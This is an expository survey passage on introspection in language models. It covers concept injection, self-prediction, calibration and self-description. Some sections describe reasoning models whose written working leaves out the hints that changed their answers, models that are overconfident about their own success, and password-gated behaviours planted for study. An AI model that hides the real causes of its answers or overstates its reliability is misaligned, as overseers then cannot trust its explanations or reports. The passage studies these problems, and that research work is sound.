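Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, says that a model shows introspective awareness only if its description of an internal state meets four criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true. | A model claims to know something that it doesn't know. |
| Grounding | If the state had been different, the description would have been different too. | A model correctly calls itself a transformer (a type of neural network), but only because its developers trained it to. |
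| Internality | The state affects the description directly, not through text the model has already written. | A model infers from its last few sentences that it is preoccupied with the sea. |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers that it is in the state, and doesn't merely put the state into words. | A researcher makes a model more likely to output "love", and it completes "I am thinking about" with that word. |

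The third criterion excludes the self-knowledge that Ryle and Bem described, because anyone who read the model's text could draw the same conclusion. The fourth excludes something close to what Bar-On calls an avowal, which expresses a state directly. Lindsey admits he has only indirect evidence that any model meets the fourth criterion.

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) set a lower standard. They require only that a model's description of its internal state be accurate and causally linked to that state. They side with writers such as Nisbett and Wilson, who give privileged access a smaller role. Siyuan Song and colleagues object that a model could meet this standard by reading its own transcript. They count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process that an outsider without special knowledge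 could use with the same amount of computation.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, propose two conditions for introspection. The first, privileged access, requires a model's report to depend on its internal states in a way that the input alone doesn't reveal. Suppose a model reads "I told my baby I hated her when she cried" and reports that its activations resemble those for wrongdoing. The report may be true, but anyone who read the sentence could have guessed it.

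Their second condition is second-order computation, which means the model must represent something about its own states, not merely use them as it does in every task. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations get too large. The rule could be very reliable without representing the activations, just as a fuse doesn't represent the current that blows it.

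These conditions describe a demanding kind of introspection, similar to Armstrong's inner scanner. Singh and colleagues accept that a model could more easily have the kind of self-knowledge that Carruthers or Byrne describes.

### Models that predict themselves

One test for privileged access is whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained some models to predict their own responses in hypothetical situations, and trained other models to predict those same responses. The models predicting themselves did better. For example, two models might have to predict whether model A's answer to a riddle would begin with a vowel. If A predicts this better than model B, although both have learned from the same examples of A's behaviour, A seems to have information about itself that B lacks.

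Singh and colleagues point out that A could do this by simulating itself. It could work out its answer to the riddle and then check the first letter. B can't do this, so A has privileged access, but it needn't represent any of its own states. Self-simulation is much like the transparency method. Lindsey calls such abilities "self-modelling" and reserves "introspection" for access to internal states.

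In 2025, Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald tested whether models can introspect about their knowledge of language, including their judgements of grammar, and found no evidence that they can. They argue that models are good at predicting other models that resemble them, and that each model resembles itself most. Similarly, a woman can predict her identical twin's answers better than a stranger can, without any access to her twin's mind. After accounting for similarity, Song and her colleagues found that models had no further advantage in predicting themselves. They tested fairly small models, so larger ones may do better. But their result means that a model's success at predicting itself isn't enough to show introspection unless researchers also rule out similarity as the explanation.

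### Injecting a concept

Lindsey's method is to change a model's internal state himself and see whether the model reports the change. To test a model with the concept of bread, he does the following:

1. He gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records its activations at one layer, just before it answers.
2. He repeats this with 100 other words and averages the results.
3. He subtracts the average from the activations for bread. This leaves a list of numbers, or vector, that represents bread as opposed to words in general.
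4. In a new conversation, he tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half the trials. He then asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
5. On some trials, he adds a multiple of the bread vector to the activations at the same layer, from just before the question until the end of the answer.

The last step follows the formula

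h′ = h + αv

where h is the list of activations for a token, v is the concept vector, and α is the strength of the injection. If h were just (5, 2, 1) and v were (0.5, −1, 0), an injection of strength 2 would change h to (6, 0, 1). Real lists are much longer. OLMo 3 32B, a model whose developers have published its weights from every stage of training, uses 5,120 numbers for each token.

The prompt is the same whether or not Lindsey injects anything, so the model can't get the answer from the text. He counts a trial as a success only if the model gives a coherent answer, says it detects a thought *before* naming the concept, and names the concept correctly. The table shows how often different kinds of model succeeded, and how often they claimed to detect a thought when he hadn't injected one.

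| Models | Successes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | About 20% at the best layer and strength | None in 100 trials |
| Seven older or smaller public Claude models | Less often | None in 100 trials |
| "Helpful-only" versions, trained to avoid refusing requests | Varied widely | Frequent in some versions |
| Base models, which have only learned to predict text | No more often than false alarms | Fairly frequent |

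Opus 4.1 performed best with injections at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, but even there it failed on most trials. After an injection of "ocean", for example, its output denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm. Lindsey ran these experiments before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer models may do better.

Lindsey also tested two simpler explanations. One was that injections make a model more likely to answer yes to any question, but they had no such effect on questions like "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" The other was that the model claims to detect a thought because this lets it talk about the injected concept, such as bread. Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials after Lindsey told it to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. When he didn't explain the experiment and only asked whether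 it was experiencing anything unusual, just two of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection.

Even a successful report may be partly invented. When Lindsey injected a vector for text in capital letters into Opus 4.1, the model correctly connected it with loudness but also described the thought as overly intense. The experiment can't show whether that description was accurate.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the one with the switched photographs. He asked a model which word came to mind as it read a sentence that had nothing to do with bread, and inserted "bread" as its reply. When he asked whether it had meant to say this, it usually said that the word was an accident. But if he had injected the bread vector while the model was reading the sentence, it more often accepted the word as its own, and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of it. Injecting an unrelated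 vector didn't have this effect, and neither did injecting the bread vector after the reply. So the model's answer seems to depend partly on its earlier activations, which the injection had altered, and not only on whether "bread" suits the sentence.

### How far to trust a detection

Suppose a model reports an injected thought in 20% of the trials that have one and 1% of the trials that don't. How much we should trust its reports depends on how common injections are. The table shows what would happen in 10,000 trials.

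| | Half the trials injected | One in 100 injected |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with an injection | 5,000 | 100 |
| Correct reports | 1,000 | 20 |
| Trials without an injection | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| False alarms | 50 | 99 |
| Share of reports that are right | 1,000 of 1,050 (95%) | 20 of 119 (17%) |

In general, if p is the proportion of trials with an injection, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, the share of reports that are right is

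pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

If half the trials include an injection, the model's denials are less informative than its reports. It would deny detecting anything 8,950 times, and only 55% of those denials would be correct.

The invented false-alarm rate of 1% is compatible with Lindsey's results, because a model with that rate would have about a 37% chance of producing no false alarms in 100 clean trials. Outside a laboratory, injections are presumably much rarer than one in 100. If a model said during an ordinary conversation that someone had tampered with its activations, this would therefore be weak evidence of tampering, unless the model's false-alarm rate were far below 1%.

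### Cues in the input

Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues that seemed to show that models can report their own activations. Ji-An's team gave a model short descriptions of behaviour, such as telling a crying baby that you love her, and used a measurement of the model's activations to sort them into two groups. They then showed the model some examples labelled by group and asked it to label new ones. It did better than chance, though nobody had told it what the labels were based on.

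But the groups also differed in ways visible in the text. A simple classifier that Singh and colleagues trained on the lists of numbers for the tokens, before any layer had processed them, did at least as well as the model. When they used an arbitrary measurement unrelated to the meaning of the descriptions, the model did barely better than it would have by always choosing the more common label.

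They found the same problem in a test of whether models can report when a prompt contradicts what they have learned, for example by saying that the capital of France is Rome. Meta's Llama 3 70B chose the correct label out of three 46% of the time. A classifier that saw only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% of the time. These results remove two apparent reasons for thinking that the models have privileged access, but they don't show that the models lack it.

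### Detecting that something is odd

This objection doesn't apply to concept injection, where the text is the same on every trial. But Singh and colleagues suspect that the models may only be detecting that something is odd, not that anyone has altered their activations. To test this, they added a "gaslight" condition with no injection, in which the prompt began by telling the model that it was obsessed with, say, sushi and had to mention it in every reply. Google's Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought on 11% of injection trials and 49% of gaslight trials.

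The researchers then allowed the models to answer that someone had manipulated the prompt. With one wording of the question, Llama 3.1 70B responded like this:

| What the researchers did | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated prompt" | "Nothing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected a concept | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 17% | 28% | 55% |
| Nothing | 12% | 22% | 66% |

The model reported an injection more than twice as often when there was one as when there wasn't, so it wasn't merely guessing. But when it detected an injection, it was almost as likely to attribute it to the prompt as to identify it correctly. In the main version of the experiment, the researchers got the best results from this model by injecting at layer 2 of about 80, much earlier than Lindsey did. An injection that early may closely resemble a change to the text, which would make the two harder to tell apart.

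It is also debatable whether a model has to know where a disturbance came from to count as introspecting. A woman can know that she feels dizzy without knowing whether the cause is wine or an ear infection. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that a model introspects when it detects an anomaly in its own activations, if its report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the disturbance into words.

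Singh and colleagues agree that a model could monitor its states without knowing where they came from. But they would still want evidence that it represents its own processing, such as evidence that it uses the same signal to express less confidence or correct itself. Their gaslight test therefore casts doubt on the claim that models detect interventions, but leaves open whether they detect their own states.

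### Apples

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, agree that models can detect injections but argue that they don't detect which concept was injected. They tested 821 concepts on two of the largest models with public weights, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers for each task, Qwen detected 54% of injections but correctly named only 14% of the concepts, while Llama detected 32% and named 13%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, though there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

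Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 75% of those guesses were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. Both models' wrong guesses tended to be common, pleasant, concrete words unrelated to the correct concept. If the models had partial access to the concept, we would expect near misses, such as "cake" for bread.

According to Lederman and Mahowald, the models sometimes name the right concept only because adding a bread vector makes any answer more likely to include the word "bread". In one test, they stopped the injection just before Qwen began its answer, and it named the right concept much less often. In another, they edited the conversation so that the model appeared to have said the injected word earlier instead of "Ok". At one layer, this raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6% to 24%, while its detection rate rose by at most about 11 percentage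 points at any layer.

If Lederman and Mahowald are right, a model's ability to correctly name what it detects adds little to the evidence for introspection. Lindsey had already said that detection was the more interesting result. A model might be like someone who wakes up sure that she has had a dream but has to guess what it was about. Lederman and Mahowald compare their results to Nisbett and Wilson's view of people, but with the difference that the model does detect something before it guesses.

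Even the detection rates may be too high. At many layers, an injection made Qwen just as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. In one setting, which used layers chosen because this happened less often there, Qwen still claimed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported an injected thought of its own more often than it made either of these claims, so a tendency to say yes explains only part of the result.

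### The parts of the model that produce the answer

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, examined the internals of Gemma 3 27B to find out how it detects injections. In the first stage they describe, parts of the model that they call "evidence carriers" respond to the injection in the layers soon after it. In the second, the evidence carriers suppress "gates" in later layers that would otherwise make the model answer no. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these act on a common set of gates. The model names the concept through largely separate mechanisms in later layers, which supports Lederman and Mahowald.

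Macar and colleagues also tested whether the model detects some concepts only because their vectors push it towards saying yes. They found the direction that best separated detected from undetected concepts, then swapped the vectors' components along that direction between the two groups. This reduced the detection rate for the first group from 66% to 39%, still well above the 9% for undetected concepts. Swapping everything except those components had almost as large an effect. So a push towards yes may contribute to detection, but it can't fully explain it.

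The ability seems to come from a late stage of training. The base version of Gemma reported an injection on about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. In OLMo, the ability first appeared when the developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers; training it only to imitate good answers wasn't enough.

Other training may hide the ability. Macar and colleagues suspect that teaching models to refuse some requests also teaches them to deny having internal states. When they removed the pattern of activations that produces refusals, Gemma detected 64% of injections instead of 11%, but its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7%. A model that detects more injections may therefore give less trustworthy reports. By the formula above, about 90% of Gemma's reports of an injection would be right if half the trials were injected, but about 8% would be if one in 100 were.

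Finding these parts of the model shows that something inside it causes the reports, but doesn't show whether the model represents its own states. Gates that stay shut until a disturbance opens them could be a more complex version of the alarm that Singh and colleagues imagined.

Zou and colleagues tested whether language models can locate a change to their own activations. They marked ten tokens in a prompt, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked the model which one they had altered. They scored only the first token of its answer, so it couldn't use anything it had already written. Three fairly small models averaged 44% to 66% correct on the trials with an injection, compared with 10% for random guessing. Random vectors of the same size produced results below chance, which is evidence that the models weren't merely responding to unusually large activations. The models also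 did poorly when the researchers put the concept's name in the text instead of injecting it.

The models were worse at recognising that nothing had happened. They correctly answered "none" on 63% to 89% of clean trials on average, but Llama 3.1 8B did so on only 13% when the researchers labelled the positions with digits in random order. Zou and colleagues had selected the concepts that the models located most accurately in earlier trials, so the models would probably do worse with concepts chosen at random.

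Heads are parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another. In these models, a group of 32 "gate heads" mainly affects whether the model reports a change, and one or two "router heads" help determine which position it reports. In one experiment, researchers replaced the gate heads' outputs with those they would have produced after an injection at one position, and the router heads' outputs with those for an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position 38% to 40% of the time and the gate heads' position only 3% to 5%. Detecting a change and locating it are therefore partly separate, just as detecting a concept and naming it seem to be.

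### Finding the altered sentence

Ely Hahami and colleagues found that injections can push models towards answering yes, so they asked models to locate an injection. A general tendency to say yes doesn't help a model choose among several sentences. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) used a version of this test with nine sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly." They added the same vector to every token of one sentence and asked OLMo 3 32B which sentence they had altered.

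They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that tries to identify the altered sentence from the model's activations just before it answers. They compared the probe's accuracy with the model's at different stages of the model's training. After 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, the same as random guessing. By the end of the base model's training, the probe had reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%.

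Early in training, a simple probe of the model's activations could identify which sentence the researchers had altered, even though the model's answers gave no sign of it. A model's failure to report a state therefore doesn't show that the information is missing from its activations. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which learned from 288 labelled examples, while the model had none.

The model's later success is less impressive than it looks, because the information is so easy to find. The probe was right 37% of the time even before training, when the model's weights were still random. In a separate test of untrained networks, Rubin and colleagues could still find traces of a stronger injection after another 256 tokens of text. Injections therefore leave traces even without training, and a model may learn to report them without being able to inspect its activations in general.

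The result also depends heavily on how the vector was injected. The vector was four times as large as typical activations, and the researchers added it at the first layer. When they added a vector of the same relative strength at layer 6, the fully trained base model was right only 37.7% of the time. They also haven't shown that the model relies on the same traces as the probe.

OLMo could locate the altered sentence without the later training that Macar and colleagues found it needed to detect injections. But the tasks differ, because a model asked "Which sentence was altered?" is told that one was. It can answer correctly without being able to tell whether any sentence was altered.

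## Whether language models can explain their answers and judge their own reliability

People who use a language model usually want to know why it gave an answer, how likely the answer is to be right, and how the model tends to behave. Researchers can test a model's self-reports about all three. A correct report might depend on the model's internal states, but the model might also have inferred it from text it has read and written, or from general knowledge about language models.

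### Planting a hint

Many recent models, called reasoning models, write out their working before they answer. This working, or chain of thought, looks like an explanation of the answer, but the answer may depend on something that the working leaves out. Researchers test this by adding a cause of their own:

1. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
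3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. They check whether the working acknowledges the hint.

If the model switches from B to C but its working discusses only chemistry, the working has probably left out what changed the answer.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method of testing explanations with planted cues to Miles Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that cues such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

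Young then tested 12 reasoning models with public weights on 498 questions, using the same kinds of hint. Text hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the working openly relied on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was largely unrelated to model size. Young also used a second method, which searched the working for keywords and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

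| What the hint tells the model | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

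The two methods disagree most about hints that cite the professor's opinion, probably because a keyword search counts any mention of him, even if the model dismisses his opinion and then uses dubious chemistry to reach the same answer. The wording of the hints also matters. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice what Chen's team had found, and suggests that this is partly because his hints were more explicit. These percentages aren't fixed properties of a model, since they vary with the method and the hints.

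All of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers, which may have made them easier to notice. He cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model's written reasoning may therefore be least informative about influences that lead it to the right answer.

The final answer usually reveals less than the working does. In a rougher count by keywords, Young found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the working but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that only the working acknowledged the hint in 55.4% of 10,506 cases, and neither the working nor the answer did in 11.8%. When only the working mentions the hint, the model has the relevant information but leaves it out of the answer. Similarly, a man may know that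 he distrusts his neighbour because of the neighbour's accent, but tell his friends it is because of the borrowed tools.

### How far the models resemble the shoppers

As in Nisbett and Wilson's study of stockings, the researchers in these experiments know about an influence that the explanations often omit. But they can also ask the same model the same question with and without the hint, and the model has no memory of the first attempt. They can therefore usually tell which answers the hint changed, which Nisbett and Wilson couldn't do with individual shoppers. Some models may still have switched to the hinted answer by chance, though Young made this less likely by using settings that reduce random variation.

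The two experiments are not directly comparable because the interviewers asked the shoppers whether position had influenced them, and the shoppers denied it, whereas Young didn't ask the models whether the hint had mattered. His results therefore show omissions rather than false denials. The shoppers also gave their reasons after choosing, while a model writes its working before its answer, which depends partly on that text. The working is therefore more like the sums someone does on paper than like a shopper's explanation. Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested how much Claude models' answers depended on their working by cutting it short or adding mistakes to it, and found that the dependence varied greatly between tasks.

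A model also doesn't need access to its internal states to acknowledge a hint. The hint is in the question, so anyone who read the question and saw the answer change could guess why. Young's rate covers only cases in which the hint changed the answer, so a model that always attributed its answer to the hint would score 100%, despite being wrong whenever the hint made no difference. A harder test would include those cases and count how often the model wrongly attributed its answer to the hint, just as Lindsey counted false alarms on trials without an injection.

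A model might pass this harder test by inference, for example by attributing its answer to the professor's hint only when that answer conflicted with everything else in its working. An inferentialist like Cassam could count this as knowledge, if language models can know anything. A model that attributed its answers to every hint it saw would sometimes be right too, but it couldn't tell those cases from the ones where it was wrong.

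### What calibration measures

A model's stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. Of the answers to which it gives a confidence of 80%, for instance, 80% should be correct. Suppose four models each answer the same ten questions and get six right, but differ in the confidence they state:

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one |
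|---|---|---|---|
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 50% |
| 80% for five (four right), 40% for five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 71% |
| 90% for all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 50% |
| 90% for the six right answers, 70% for the four wrong ones | 0.34 | 0.20 | 100% |

To find the calibration error, we group answers by stated confidence, take the gap between that confidence and the proportion correct in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. In the last row this gives 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.34. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The last column counts a tie as half.

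The first model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this point about any model that always states its overall accuracy. Although the last model is badly overconfident, a user who noticed the pattern could throw out every answer with a stated confidence below 90%.

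The best recent models do well on short questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103 (lower is better). Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. A volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105, but one person's score is weak evidence of how people in general would do.

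A low Brier score can partly reflect a model's accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right, so it would have scored about 0.143 if it had always stated 82.7% confidence. Its actual score was better, so its stated confidence carried some information about which answers were right. But that information needn't have come from inside the model. A quarter of the questions were about things such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, which anyone could see a model was unlikely to know.

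*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident, although most predicted their successes better than chance. Several became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that a Gemini model, after finishing its tasks, estimated its chance of success at 77% but had succeeded on only 22% of them. Telling models to look for bugs in their work, instead of asking whether it was right, tended to reduce overconfidence the most.

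Models don't reliably correct this after they fail. Barkan found that some models lowered their confidence after failing and others didn't. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) cites work in which models struggled to adjust their confidence to their past performance, a limitation the work didn't find in people.

### Whether an outsider predicts as well

Researchers have also tested whether a model can judge its own reliability better than another model can. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Meta's Llama 3 70B to predict whether it would answer a question correctly, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B to make the same predictions about Llama. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. These figures are weak evidence by themselves, because Llama answered about 78% of such questions correctly, so always predicting success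 would have been about as accurate. But Xiao and colleagues found no advantage for self-prediction in other settings either. A much smaller model that they trained on the track records of eight models also predicted Llama's successes better than Llama's own confidence did.

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran (not the philosopher) and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer each of a large set of questions. When one model said yes and another said no, the model that said yes was hardly more likely to do better, and this small advantage disappeared once they accounted for differences in overall ability. They conclude that Claude's assessments of itself describe Gemini's performance about as well as Claude's own. On factual questions, the models seemed to agree on which questions were hard and to differ mainly in how readily they said yes.

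When Moran and Whiting asked reasoning models whether they could solve a mathematics problem, the models' working showed that they often tried to solve it first. Moran and Whiting therefore don't count mathematics as the exception it first seemed to be, because they were looking for the ability to judge one's capacities without using them. Trying is still a good way to find out, just as someone who wants to know whether she can lift a suitcase may reasonably try to lift it.

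Some information about a model's reliability seems to be private to it. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, point out that models succeed and fail on mostly the same questions, so an outsider can predict one model's mistakes from another's. They trained classifiers to predict a model's success from its own activations or from another model's, and compared them on questions where only one of the two models was right. Using the model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics.

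Those classifiers read the activations directly, so they don't show that the models use this information when they state their confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models largely fail to use it. The activations contained a pattern that tracked accuracy well, but it was almost unrelated to the pattern behind stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites a study reporting that models compute their confidence while answering and retrieve it later to state it. If both findings are right, a model's stated confidence can reflect an internal state and still be a poor guide to whether its answer is correct.

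Training can improve the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that after training, a model gave most of its wrong answers with low confidence instead of high, apparently because it made better use of a signal it already had. But the improvement may not carry over to new subjects. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition When Trained to Predict Their Own Accuracy*, Yax and Oudever (2026) trained ten models to state their confidence before answering factual questions. On questions like those in training, the models' confidence tracked their accuracy. On other subjects, it tracked their consistency, or how strongly they favoured one answer over the others. A model that always answered "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia would therefore state high confidence in a wrong answer.

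A model can know something about itself even if it judges its reliability by how hard a question is for models in general. People make the same kind of judgment. Someone who has never tried to recall the fifth word of chapter seven of a novel knows that she can't, because hardly anyone can. Such knowledge holds only when the model is typical, so it fails where models differ, which is where a user choosing between their answers most needs it.

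### Describing a habit nobody mentioned

Researchers can also train a model to behave in a certain way and then ask it to describe its behaviour. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risky or cautious choices. The examples never labelled the choices as risky or cautious, but the models later described themselves accurately. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, note that the models may have access to the tendency, or the training may only have taught them a new self-description along with the new habit.

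Plunkett and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a flat. Each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each of five attributes. Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor space, and the flats differ only in those two attributes. A flat that scores 0.5 for height and 0.9 for space gets 80 × 0.5 − 40 × 0.9 = 4 points from them. A flat that scores 0.4 and 0.2 gets 24, so he takes the second. The training data included 50 of each character's choices but never the weights.

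The researchers then estimated the weights from the models' new choices and, in separate conversations, asked the models how heavily they weighed each feature. The table shows the correlations between the reported and estimated weights.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports about other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

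This rules out the easiest kinds of inference. The models couldn't look back at their choices, which were in other conversations, and they couldn't use common sense to infer how Macbeth feels about ceilings when his preferences were assigned at random. The first row of the table shows that guessing didn't work. Training on accurate reports also helped with characters for whom the models had received no weights, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. Common sense could explain more of the accuracy for these characters, since a model may rely on the same assumptions about Jean Valjean's taste in cereal when it chooses for him and when it describes his preferences.

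Plunkett and colleagues compare the trained models to the people in Morris's research, for whom they give a correlation of about 0.80. But those people chose for themselves and weren't trained by being given the right weights. It is also debatable whether the models were reporting on *themselves*. A model might have learned that Macbeth likes high ceilings, and used that fact both to choose for him and to answer questions about him. This would be like the transparency method.

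Plunkett's team takes no position on whether the models introspect, and Singh and colleagues repeat the team's caution that the reports may come from stored self-knowledge rather than from monitoring a decision as it happens. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) gives some reason to suspect a simple mechanism in cases like Betley's, since adding a single fixed vector to a model's activations could make it describe itself as if it had the trained habit. A vector that made everything to do with risk more prominent might lead a model both to gamble and to call itself bold. It is harder to see how such a general effect could produce 500 random weights, many of them negative.

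### Whether the report and the choice share a cause

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for the mechanism by repeating the experiment on Qwen3 models, whose activations they could examine. The 32-billion-parameter model learned to make good choices before it learned to describe them. Early in training, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. Later the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, though nobody had trained it to report anything. Smaller models learned to choose about as well but not to report accurately, and two of them tended to report the opposite of what they did.

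Atkinson and colleagues think a model can report a preference only if training stores it in a layer early enough for the parts that produce descriptions to use it. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the preferences had moved five or six layers earlier by the time the reports became accurate. They then retrained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of a 14-billion-parameter model that couldn't report its preferences, and its reports became markedly more accurate.

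The researchers also measured how much each part of a model's newly trained weights contributed to its choices and to its reports. The two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in 32 models that reported accurately and 0.08 in 32 that didn't, on a scale where 1 means identical. This is the best evidence so far that some accurate reports share a cause with the behaviour they describe. However, all the accurate models were built on the later stage of the 32-billion-parameter model and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier stage, so the gap in similarity may come from some other difference between the two stages.

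If the same training produces both a model's habits and its descriptions of them, it is more reasonable to call those descriptions knowledge, even if the model never monitors its decisions. Suppose a girl's parents teach her to share, and she comes to think of herself as generous without ever noticing what she does. If the teaching reliably produces both the habit and the belief, she isn't right by luck. But if she later stops sharing and still thinks she is generous, her belief no longer depends on the habit. Researchers could test for this in a model by training it out of a habit and seeing whether its description changes.

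Other researchers train models to describe their own habits. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), researchers first give many copies of a model different known behaviours, such as answering mathematics questions correctly only after a password. They then train a single add-on that makes each copy describe its own behaviour, and test it on copies not used in training. They can score the descriptions because they chose the behaviours. The add-on would be most useful for finding behaviours that nobody chose or knows about, but it would help little with those if it had only learned which kinds of behaviour researchers tend to install.
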